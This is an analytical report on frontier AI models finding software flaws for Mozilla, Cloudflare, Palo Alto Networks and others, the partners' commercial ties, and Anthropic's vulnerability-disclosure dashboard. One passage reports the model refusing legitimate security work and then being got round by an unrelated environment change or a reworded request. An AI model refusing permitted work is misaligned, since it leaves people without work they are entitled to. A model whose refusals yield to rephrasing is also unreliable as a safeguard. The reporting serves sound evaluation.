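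Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to be usable at scale. That changed once a model could run its own test cases, because the harness could then discard claims it couldn't reproduce.

Cisco has published a general design for such systems, the Foundry Security Spec, but didn't release its own program because the code is too closely tied to its internal systems. The design has eight core roles, including a detector, a validator and one that tracks how much of the code the search has covered. It also has about 130 requirements and eleven principles, each of which Cisco added after a failure in its own work. The search ends when it has covered a minimum amount of code and further findings are no longer worth their cost. If the agents confirm a flaw that Cisco's existing detection rules missed, the engineers can turn it into a new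 rule, which programmers' AI assistants can use to avoid the same mistake. Cisco wants a human to have the final say on security decisions.

Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 products with several models, including Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends using more than one model because different models found different flaws.

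Fixing the bugs still took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Cloudflare let the model write some patches, and a few of them fixed the original bug but broke something else. Cloudflare warns against the two-hour patching targets that some security teams have adopted, because checking that a fix hasn't broken anything can take a day.

The model also refused some legitimate work, although Anthropic had given Cloudflare a version without the additional safeguards on its public models. It once refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed after Cloudflare made an unrelated change to the project's environment. Another time it confirmed several serious memory bugs but wouldn't write an exploit to demonstrate them until someone reworded the request. The number of flaws a partner finds therefore depends partly on how its engineers phrase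 their instructions.

### The main numbers

Anthropic's progress report of 22 May includes the largest figure and results for a few partners. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks have given their own breakdowns.

| Who searched | Result | What the number counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 partners together | More than 10,000 | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare | 2,000, of which 400 were high or critical | Bugs in the systems its service depends on most | Anthropic |
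| Mozilla | 271 | Security bugs fixed in Firefox 150: 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low | Mozilla |
| Palo Alto Networks | 26, covering 75 separate issues | CVEs in its May security release, against a usual monthly total of fewer than five | Palo Alto Networks |

The total of more than 10,000 flaws averages about 200 per partner, consistent with Anthropic's statement that most partners had each found hundreds. Anthropic said the partners found them in one month, but it published the figure 45 days after the launch, and many partners had started weeks before the launch. It didn't say who rated the flaws or how many of them engineers had confirmed. If only 62.4% held up, as in Anthropic's open-source scan, 10,000 would fall to about 6,200, though the partners may already have removed the weaker findings.

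Cloudflare's engineering account, published four days before Anthropic's report, doesn't include the figure of 2,000. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but neither company gave the rate. The rate would also depend on the stage at which it was measured, because Cloudflare sets its harness to over-report at first and removes the noise later.

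About two thirds of Mozilla's bugs were high severity, while a fifth of Cloudflare's were high or critical. The difference doesn't mean that Firefox was less secure, because the two organisations rate different kinds of software and Mozilla's early experiments targeted ways out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer.

Anthropic also wrote that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, a figure that probably comes from comparing its 26 CVEs with the normal five or fewer. Comparing the 75 issues with the usual CVE total would overstate the increase, because one CVE can cover several issues. Palo Alto Networks credits AI models with most of the findings but doesn't say how many came from Mythos rather than the other models. The release also followed the company's first full scan, which would have found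 flaws that had built up over years.

Some details of Palo Alto Networks' account are uncertain. The guide dates the company's first tests of Mythos to 7 April, but the company's statement for the Glasswing launch described several weeks of earlier work. The security blog flyingpenguin argues that the company's advisory feed contradicts the guide in at least three ways.

Cisco executive Anthony Grieco said the company had done about eight years' work in eight weeks, according to Techzine, which adds that the new models weren't the only reason. That implies a speed-up of about fifty times, but the figure depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, which nobody can check directly.

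Mythos Preview also did useful work that a count of flaws leaves out. At one partner bank, it helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### How much of the Firefox rise came from the model

Anthropic pointed out that Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview in Firefox 150 (271) as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148 (22). Minor bugs don't explain the rise, because the number of high-severity flaws grew just as fast, from 14 to 180. The new model may not account for the whole increase, though, because other things had also changed.

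| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic's researchers, with advice from Mozilla | Mozilla's own engineers |
| Tools | Anthropic's testing tools, with people checking the first findings by hand | Mozilla's harness, connected to its fuzzing and bug-tracking systems |
| Code covered | The JavaScript engine first, then other areas; nearly 6,000 C++ files in all | Files and functions across the browser, chosen by engineers and automated signals |
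| Length of search | Two weeks | Not stated |
| Computing cost | Not stated | Not stated |

Outsiders did most of the earlier search. Anthropic says its researchers sent Mozilla 112 reports, at first checking each one themselves and later submitting them in bulk at Mozilla's request. In the second search, people who knew the browser's code chose where to look and could adjust the harness when their colleagues complained about bad reports.

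The twelvefold rise therefore reflects a better model, a better harness and differences in effort and coverage. The model would account for the whole rise if the other changes made no difference, but for only a fourfold rise if they tripled the yield and the effects multiply. Mozilla credits both the models and its own improved techniques but does not say how much each contributed.

Mythos Preview appears to have contributed a good deal to the rise in the number of security bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It had already built its pipeline and found serious bugs with public models before it got access to Mythos Preview, so having the pipeline can't by itself explain the jump in April. But its engineers were still improving and expanding the pipeline, which may also have increased the total.

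Besides the 271 bugs, Mozilla fixed 41 in April that outsiders had reported and 111 that it had found internally. The 111 fell into three roughly equal groups: bugs that Mythos Preview had found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other models had found in the same pipeline, and bugs found by methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the bugs fixed that month, and other models using the same harness found about 37, a ratio of about eight to one.

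Even this comparison isn't fair, because Mozilla doesn't say how long it ran each model, and it had good reason to give the strongest one most of the computing time. Opus 4.6 had also searched parts of Firefox earlier, so some of its best finds were fixed before April. On the other hand, earlier work had removed some of the easier bugs from the code Mythos Preview searched, so the comparison with Firefox 148 may understate Mythos Preview's advantage.

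Cloudflare's experience suggests a smaller gap. When it ran other leading models in the same harness, they found "a fair number" of the same bugs. They mostly fell short at combining several weaknesses into a working attack or proving that a bug was exploitable. Cloudflare gives no figures for this comparison either.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Mythos Preview is much better at proving flaws than at spotting them. Mozilla's harness discards suspected bugs that the model can't reproduce, so a model that notices the same bugs but writes better tests will have a higher count. On this evidence, the new model probably increased the number of bugs Mozilla found severalfold, but nobody has measured a tenfold improvement from the model alone.

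Mozilla could settle the question by running both models through the same harness, on the same version of Firefox and with the same computing budget. It says swapping models is trivial once the pipeline exists. But its engineers would have to sort through many bugs they already knew about, which would take time from protecting users. Anthropic's controlled comparison of the two models on Firefox doesn't settle the question, because it measured how well the models exploit known flaws.

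### OpenAI's search of Firefox in November

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its new model to discover 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI said that Mozilla had rated the flaws high-severity and had begun releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. OpenAI also showed that 30 known issues were worse than thought.

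OpenAI searched for the flaws itself, as Anthropic had for Firefox 148. Mozilla's rating is more convincing than one from OpenAI would have been, because Mozilla gains nothing by exaggerating the flaws in its browser.

Comparing these 81 flaws with the 180 high-severity ones from April doesn't show which model is better, because GPT-6 Cyber searched a browser that Mozilla had been fixing with AI models for months. Firefox had also changed in the meantime, and it has had a faster release cycle since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Mythos Preview may have missed some of the 81 in April, while later changes may have introduced others.

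In OpenAI's tests on Linux, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. These exploits let someone who already has limited access to a machine gain greater control over it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same harness, so the nearly sixfold gain is easier to credit to the model than Mozilla's twelvefold rise. The test is still incomplete, because the 55% excludes any flaws that GPT-6 Cyber tried and failed to reproduce, and the two models may not have had equal time. OpenAI sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

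### What a count of flaws can show

The Firefox results are strong evidence that these models find real flaws in mature, heavily tested products. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, but it published twelve early so that others could judge their quality. One describes a 15-year-old flaw in the code for a common label on web forms, and another a 20-year-old flaw in XSLT, a language for converting documents. A third shows that a table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow a number in the layout code, a flaw that fuzzers had missed for years. Mozilla doesn't say which model found each bug, but it assigned many engineers to work on them, which is further evidence that the bugs were real.

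Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone aren't a reliable measure, partly because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves. Mozilla grouped the 316 bugs its own teams found and fixed in Firefox 150 under three CVEs. It has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each internally found memory bug. Someone who counted only CVEs could mistake that policy change for a sharp decline in Firefox's security.

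A count of successes also leaves out failures. Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that hedged findings vastly outnumbered solid ones. Mythos Preview did better, but Cloudflare doesn't say by how much. Mozilla's logs recorded many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by tampering with the template objects JavaScript uses to build other objects. Human researchers had escaped this way before Mozilla closed the route by locking the templates. The total of 271 doesn't include these failed attempts, which reflect well on Firefox's design.

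Flaws that the model misses are harder to count, but partners who use several models could estimate them. Suppose one model finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 150, and 100 are on both lists. The second model found half of the first one's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the program has about 300. The two models together found 250, so about 50 remain. The real number would probably be higher, because models tend to find the same easy flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both ran several models on their code, but neither has published the overlap.

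The number of flaws also doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) asked how many of them could be exploited by anyone other than a few states. Mozilla can't answer that because it generally doesn't build exploits. It rates a memory bug as high severity if the program crashes in a characteristic way, because it assumes a determined attacker could exploit the bug. One such bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser, since the attacker must still escape the sandbox and get past the operating system's defences. In some tests, Mozilla skips the first part of an attack by assuming that the attacker already controls the sandboxed process, and lets the model rewrite the code running there.

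OpenAI said that in August it found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that could be used together to corrupt memory and break out of one of V8's internal barriers. An attacker might well prefer that pair to dozens of isolated crashes.

Partners also have advantages that most attackers lack. Cloudflare's agents could read and compile its private source code, and its engineers knew which systems mattered. A criminal with the same model would have to attack those systems from outside. Firefox's code is public, so Mozilla's results are a better guide to what an attacker could find.

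## Partners' commercial ties and the limits on what they publish

Amazon's cloud division was among the first companies to use Claude Mythos Preview. Amazon also owns about a seventh of Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells access to its models and builds rival models. In the prospectus for its stock market listing on 19 November, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it would be difficult to foresee or reduce all the resulting conflicts of interest (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

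The public relies on partners like these for much of what it knows about the model. But when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it listed the partners without mentioning that any of them had invested in Anthropic.

### Who owns, supplies and resells

The final prospectus gives exact stakes for Amazon and Google. For Microsoft and NVIDIA, the clearest public figures are the sums they agreed to invest. CRN's *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Inks Microsoft, Nvidia Deals* gives their November 2025 commitments, and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports a further $26 billion that a group of suppliers agreed to invest at the listing.

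| Launch partner | Money in Anthropic | What Anthropic buys from it | Sells access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of the shares, plus notes that could raise its stake to 23.6% | At least $110 billion of computing by April 2036 | Yes |
| Google | 13.4% of the shares | At least $121.3 billion of computing by July 2033 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, and part of the $26 billion | $30 billion of computing | Yes |
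| NVIDIA | Up to $10 billion agreed in 2025, and $10 billion of the $26 billion | Computing capacity that uses its chips | No |
| Broadcom | Part of the $26 billion, and up to $42 billion in loans | Leased chips | No |

NVIDIA's latest purchase, $10 billion at the listing price, bought less than 1% of Anthropic, which is small compared with the holdings of Amazon and Google. Broadcom, by contrast, is a lender. It accepts notes instead of cash rent for its chips, and the interest is added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom therefore needs Anthropic to stay financially healthy enough to repay it.

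Much of this money circulates among the same companies. When Microsoft and NVIDIA invested in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to buy computing from Microsoft that runs on NVIDIA's chips. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) noted that such arrangements had "raised eyebrows".

These investors can't simply tell Anthropic what to do, but they can still profit from good news about a model. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners", while a single special share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

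Other partners have commercial ties too. Caproasia (2026) lists Cisco's investment arm among Anthropic's backers. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which OpenAI named as supporters of its cyber programme, helped sell Anthropic's shares. Microsoft has a large interest in both developers. Parameter put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27%, worth $135 billion, in November 2025. The stake had been 32.5% before OpenAI's fundraising diluted it, according to Siegler.

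These commercial ties were harder to see when partners first reported their results. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned, which outsiders estimated to be in the mid-to-high teens. Readers could still find the value of the stake with some effort. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a quarterly filing that put it at about $74 billion on 31 March, a week before Glasswing's launch.

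Company filings still disclose these ties only in part. The advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its suppliers' and investors' filings from the same year and found 18 ties, only four of which both sides named. Google's parent, Alphabet, refers to Anthropic, a huge customer, only as "a private company". The prospectus's sections on people and companies with close ties to Anthropic cover holders of voting shares, so they omit the largest commercial relationships.

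### How a tie could affect what partners report

An investor in Anthropic gains when the model's reputation improves. At the listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion, so a 1% rise in Anthropic's value would earn Amazon about $1.6 billion on paper. That is 16 times the value of all the free credits Anthropic set aside for Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that such gains added $16.8 billion to Amazon's first-quarter pre-tax profit, more than half the total. Glasswing didn't cause that gain, which followed a funding round and the conversion of some of Amazon's notes into shares.

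Anthropic must pay its suppliers Amazon and Google the minimum sums in the table even if it doesn't use the computing power, so neither would lose that money by publishing an awkward finding. But both need Anthropic to earn enough to pay them. They also earn a fee when customers buy Claude through their clouds. According to Lichtenberg, cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, four times their 11% share in 2023.

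Competition gives partners a reason not to praise a rival's model. Google sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and now has its own cyber models. If its engineers learn where Mythos fails, Google has a good reason to keep those findings private, because they could help it build a better model. These ties do not necessarily all push in the same direction, and Google's security engineers may not think about its investments at all. Nothing in the public record shows that a partner altered a finding for money.

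Security vendors also have mixed motives. They can attract customers by saying that attackers will soon have frightening new tools and that their own products, some of which use these models, are the answer. In a post by Peterson, for example, Sophos told customers that it was "proud to join" Glasswing and warned how much faster attackers could now work. A vendor that calls the model overrated undermines its own sales pitch and risks annoying Anthropic, which can withdraw its access at any time. But Anthropic also sells a code-scanning product, Claude Security, which gives some vendors a reason to play down what its models can do.

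The selection of which results are published may matter more than any slant in an individual report, because it can mislead the public even if every account is accurate. Suppose 50 partners try a model, and 20 find it very useful, 20 find it moderately useful and 10 find it a waste of time. If ten from the first group, four from the second and none from the third publish accounts, the public reads 14 accounts, ten of them (71%) enthusiastic, although only 40% of partners found the model very useful.

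The developer then selects again from what partners tell it. Anthropic published its progress report in the same month that it raised $65 billion from investors. Its later stock market filing included customer case studies, one of them on Mozilla. A company doesn't have to include its less impressive customers in such documents, so the examples are best read as showing what can go right.

### Share prices in March and April

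Shares in security companies fell in late March after Fortune revealed that Mythos existed. Nolan reports falls of 5% to 11% at seven companies, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and SentinelOne, as investors worried that AI would reduce demand for traditional security products. When Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners on 7 April, CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% and Palo Alto Networks' rose nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. It was CrowdStrike's best day in more than six months, though the gain didn't quite make up for its 7% fall in March.

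The obvious explanation is that investors had feared Anthropic would replace these companies and were relieved to see it working with them. If so, being a named partner was worth a lot of money to a vendor before most of the results were public, and gave it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

But other news could have contributed. Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* mentions that JPMorgan had named Palo Alto Networks its top pick in cybersecurity. JPMorgan was itself a Glasswing partner, although that doesn't mean the project influenced its analysts. The shares also gained overnight after news of a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, according to Inshorts' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto jump on Anthropic AI partnership* (2026).

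A better test would compare the two companies with similar ones that Anthropic hadn't named. If Zscaler and SentinelOne had risen 4% on the same day, for instance, only about two percentage points of CrowdStrike's gain would be left to explain. Even a careful comparison would measure only investors' expectations, which are poor evidence of how well the model finds flaws.

### What encourages candour

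Partners do criticise the models in public. Cloudflare described legitimate requests that Mythos Preview refused and patches that broke other code. Palo Alto Networks advised customers to use several models because each missed flaws that others found, which goes against the interests of any developer hoping to be the only supplier. Both companies sell to technical customers who may try the same methods, so promising too much could embarrass the companies.

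Competition between developers also helps loosen the limits on what partners can publish. Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality rules in May, around the time OpenAI launched Daybreak, which Gizmodo describes as much less secretive than Glasswing from the start. The timing doesn't prove a causal link, but a developer is at a disadvantage when its partners can't discuss its model but a competitor's partners can discuss theirs.

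The law requires some disclosure, mostly about attacks. Companies listed in the United States must report a cyber attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one. Neither rule requires a company to announce that it found and fixed a flaw before anyone exploited it, or that a model searched its code and found nothing.

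Securities law led Anthropic to candidly describe its partners as investors and competitors in a prospectus, where leaving out an important risk can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic had no comparable duty to describe those ties in its Glasswing announcement.

### Why partners keep quiet

The best reason to withhold findings is to protect users who haven't yet installed a fix. Anthropic gave this reason in May for publishing only totals and a few examples, and promised much more detail once fixes were widely in place. The reason is convincing, but it should apply only for a limited time. Under Anthropic's timetable of 90 days plus another 45, even a flaw that a partner reported a month after the launch could be published by 19 September. However, that timetable covers flaws in other people's software, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product can decide when to publish it.

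Partners could publish a good deal before flaws are fixed. They could report the hours engineers spent, the amount of code they searched, the cost and the number of false reports, none of which would reveal where the flaws are. The number of serious unfixed flaws in a particular product needs more care because publishing it might attract attackers. A partner could delay that figure or combine it with other companies' figures. It could also publish a hash commitment for each finding, so that outsiders could later check that it hadn't quietly dropped the embarrassing ones.

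Contracts were another obstacle to publishing, at least in the first weeks. According to Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, Anthropic said there was never a specific Glasswing confidentiality agreement. It said partners had asked for protections in the agreements they signed because they worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets themselves. Quartz (2026) says more bluntly that partners had to keep findings inside the programme.

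Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, argued in a letter on 18 May that no contract should stop a company from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic had begun telling partners about looser rules the week before, so his letter can't have prompted the change, though similar complaints may have. Partners can now generally reveal their Glasswing membership and share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies, journalists or the public, if they follow responsible disclosure norms. Some of this sharing never reaches the public. Quartz reports that American banks with access were passing findings to smaller banks without it.

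The new rules let each partner decide what to publish, so confidentiality towards Anthropic no longer explains much of the partners' silence. A partner may still have promised secrecy to its own customers, but it could publish its methods and overall results without naming anyone. Anthropic could also publish the standard confidentiality clauses.

Commercial interest is the hardest reason to identify, because a company can easily present it as one of the others. A firm may not want customers to know how many flaws its product had, or rivals to know which model worked best. Comparing what a company has published with what it has left out is a useful check. If it has announced how many real flaws a model found, it can't plausibly claim that publishing the number of false alarms would endanger users. Source code, unreleased products and negotiated prices are legitimate secrets, but almost everything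 else about a finished search could be public.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for partners and developers to disclose their financial ties whenever they publish results. Amazon, for example, could say in one sentence that it owns 14.6% of Anthropic, supplies its computing and sells its models. Medical journals already ask authors for similar statements. Disclosure should be expected even when the tie is small relative to the partner's business, because Google's enormous contract with Anthropic is worth only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue each year. Disclosure wouldn't remove the conflict, and it might lead some readers to dismiss sound work, but it would let readers take the conflict into account.

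A common reporting form would do more about missing failures. Partners could record:

- the model and its settings
- the code searched and the hours spent
- the number of findings, and how many engineers confirmed, rejected or never checked
- who rated the severity, and how many flaws now have a fix

Partners could register each large search before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that missing reports would be noticeable and partners couldn't report only their successes. Filling in the form would take engineers away from repairs, and companies would probably interpret some of the categories differently. It would make sense to begin with large partners and a short form, and to exempt volunteers.

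Publishing the terms of access would be even less of a burden. Outsiders could then see whether a partner may criticise the model, compare it with a rival's or share failed results. Anthropic has already published far more sensitive contracts with Amazon, Broadcom and Google as part of its stock market filing. According to Rijo, it blacked out details such as chip prices and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding. It could publish a Glasswing agreement with similar redactions.

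Testers without a commercial stake need money as well as access. Even 1% of Glasswing's credits would pay for dozens of large searches, although checking the results would cost extra. The source of the money also matters. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks on which Mythos Preview came first. This isn't evidence of rigging, and there might be fewer benchmarks without such support. But there would be less reason to doubt the results if the money came from a fund that several developers and governments paid into, and those contributors had no say over which testers received it.

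Anthropic's own suggestion in April was more ambitious. It wrote that an independent body, bringing together companies and public organisations, might eventually be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. That body would continue the work, but wouldn't necessarily check partners' claims. In June Anthropic spoke more generally of helping the industry create "new initiatives, standards, and infrastructure". In October it reorganised access and moved Glasswing's members into a programme that it runs itself.

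Some existing organisations do parts of the job. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, confirms findings and helps distribute patches, but it isn't independent of government. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that Anthropic funds, helps maintainers handle reports. The auditors planned under the White House Accord will examine developers, so partners' failed searches are outside their main task.

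Aviation offers a possible model for collecting those failures. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system. The aviation regulator pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, removes names and publishes the lessons. A similar body could collect partners' results and release them without identifying anyone. It would need strong security, because attackers would want its records of unfixed flaws, and reliable funding, so that it didn't depend on the companies it was assessing. Anonymity would also be difficult in industries with few partners. Even with Apple's name removed, for example, a report about a phone operating system could only be about a very small number of companies.

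## The public record of flaws and how far it can be checked

Outsiders have no list they can use to check partners' results, including the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported for them in May. Anthropic does publish a list for its own search of open-source software. Its disclosure dashboard, online since 22 May, gives running totals and a ledger of individual findings. The dashboard's 2 November update covers flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found over the previous year. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the dashboard doesn't include flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly fixes.

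The word "disclosed" on Anthropic's dashboard is easy to misread because it means that Anthropic has told the maintainer, not the public, about a flaw. Coopersmith (2026) pointed this out to other security specialists in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* the day after the launch.

### How a hash commitment works

The ledger holds only a hash commitment for a flaw that is still secret. A hash is a fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash.

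One flaw that Anthropic has since made public was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. For a flaw like this, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the following steps:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format. The document names the project and the version of the code, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and gives the severity ratings available at that point.
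2. It calculates the document's hash with a standard method called SHA-3-512.
3. It publishes the hash and a date in the ledger, but nothing else.
4. After telling the maintainer, it adds the finding's status and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and publishes the document.
5. Anyone can then download the document, calculate its hash and compare the result with the ledger.

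The format has to be exact, down to the order of the fields, because one extra space would change the hash. If the two hashes match, Anthropic hasn't altered the document since it calculated the first one. For example, it can't have improved a vague report after seeing the maintainer's fix or changed the model's original severity rating.

A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, because a false report can be hashed too. It is also weak evidence of when the model found the flaw, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that the document existed by the time they first saw its hash, and Anthropic updates the ledger occasionally, in large batches.

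Anthropic also chooses which findings to commit to. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, about a fifth of the number of suspected flaws. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, but if it withdraws a finding before publication, outsiders see only the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn". It had withdrawn 419 entries by November. Some withdrawals are harmless, since even an edit to the details requires a new hash and entry, but outsiders can't tell those from mistakes.

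### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic counts as a candidate every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that its models produce. A candidate can then reach the maintainer by either of two routes. On the first, one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report. On the second, Anthropic sends the finding directly, without that check, often because the maintainer has asked for everything. On the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

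| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 36.6% of all reports |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
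| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

The firms had confirmed more than three times as many findings as Anthropic had reported by that route. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Others were flaws that somebody had already reported. Only 193 ledger entries were marked as not yet reported, so many confirmed findings probably have no published hash.

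The 629 patches are 12.4% of the flaws maintainers were told about and 1.7% of all candidates. The first figure is the fairer measure of how often a report leads to a fix, because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported. "Patched" means the maintainer has released a fix, not that users have installed it.

Counting public identifiers instead of patches would not be much better. Anthropic lists 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories, for a total of 733. One finding can have both, and some have two CVE numbers, including a flaw in FreeBSD's terminal code. An identifier can also exist before a fix does.

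### What the 94.2% measures

The 94.2% true positive rate applies only to the one in six candidates that a firm has reviewed, not to the other 31,590 or to the direct reports, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives.

The rate also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic includes both because the firms assess each report before the maintainer sees it. It calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though that number lags.

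The share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed rose from 90.8% in May to 91.4% in late August and 94.2% in November. New reviews can't explain all of the latest rise. On 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November they had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number confirmed had risen by 1,433. Even if the firms confirmed every newly reviewed finding, at least 65 older ones must have gone from unconfirmed to confirmed. The firms may simply have corrected errors or settled doubtful cases, but Anthropic doesn't mention this in its notes on changes between updates.

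VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls it odd that the rate rose while Anthropic was marking more findings as duplicates or withdrawing them. Duplicates are a poor reason to doubt the rate, because a flaw the model reports twice is still real, but they do mean that the 6,009 confirmed findings may represent fewer separate flaws. Withdrawals are a better reason for doubt, since a firm may have wrongly confirmed some of the withdrawn findings.

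### Forty-five reports to cURL

A maintainer can be much stricter than a security firm about what counts as a vulnerability. On 5 November the cURL project received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic had launched in October. The service sends its findings to enrolled projects without human review. Anthropic's analysis had rated one of the flaws medium severity and the rest low.

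Stenberg (2026), who leads cURL's maintainers, says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The 91% is close to the firms' 94.2%, so much of the disagreement over accuracy may be about definitions. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He noted that cURL had recently raised its threshold. VulnCheck questions Anthropic's true positive rate, citing an earlier count in which cURL had rejected 19 of the first 34 reports. But those 19 were mostly real bugs, and no outside firm had reviewed them.

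cURL is also an unusually hard target. In the eight to ten months before its first Mythos scan in May, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes. That first scan was the case in which only one of Mythos's five findings was a real security flaw, and even that one was of low severity. It also turned up about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", although he thought modern AI tools in general were far better than traditional code analysers. He never used the model himself. He had signed a contract for access, but after weeks of delay he accepted an offer from someone with access to run the scan for him.

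An average can also hide the most important finding, because a tally counts a serious flaw the same as a trivial one. This autumn Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find what Stenberg called one of the worst vulnerabilities in cURL in a long time. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that cURL kept using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, under rare conditions, run code on the user's machine.

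The dashboard also can't show which flaws a model missed. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in cURL. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days the security company AISLE had found six flaws that received CVE numbers. AISLE sells a competing system and had an incentive to publicise the result, but the CVEs are public.

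### The estimate of 3,900 serious flaws

In May, Anthropic wrote that its open-source scan was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had by then rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 62.4% of them. Applying that share to all 6,202 gives about 3,870.

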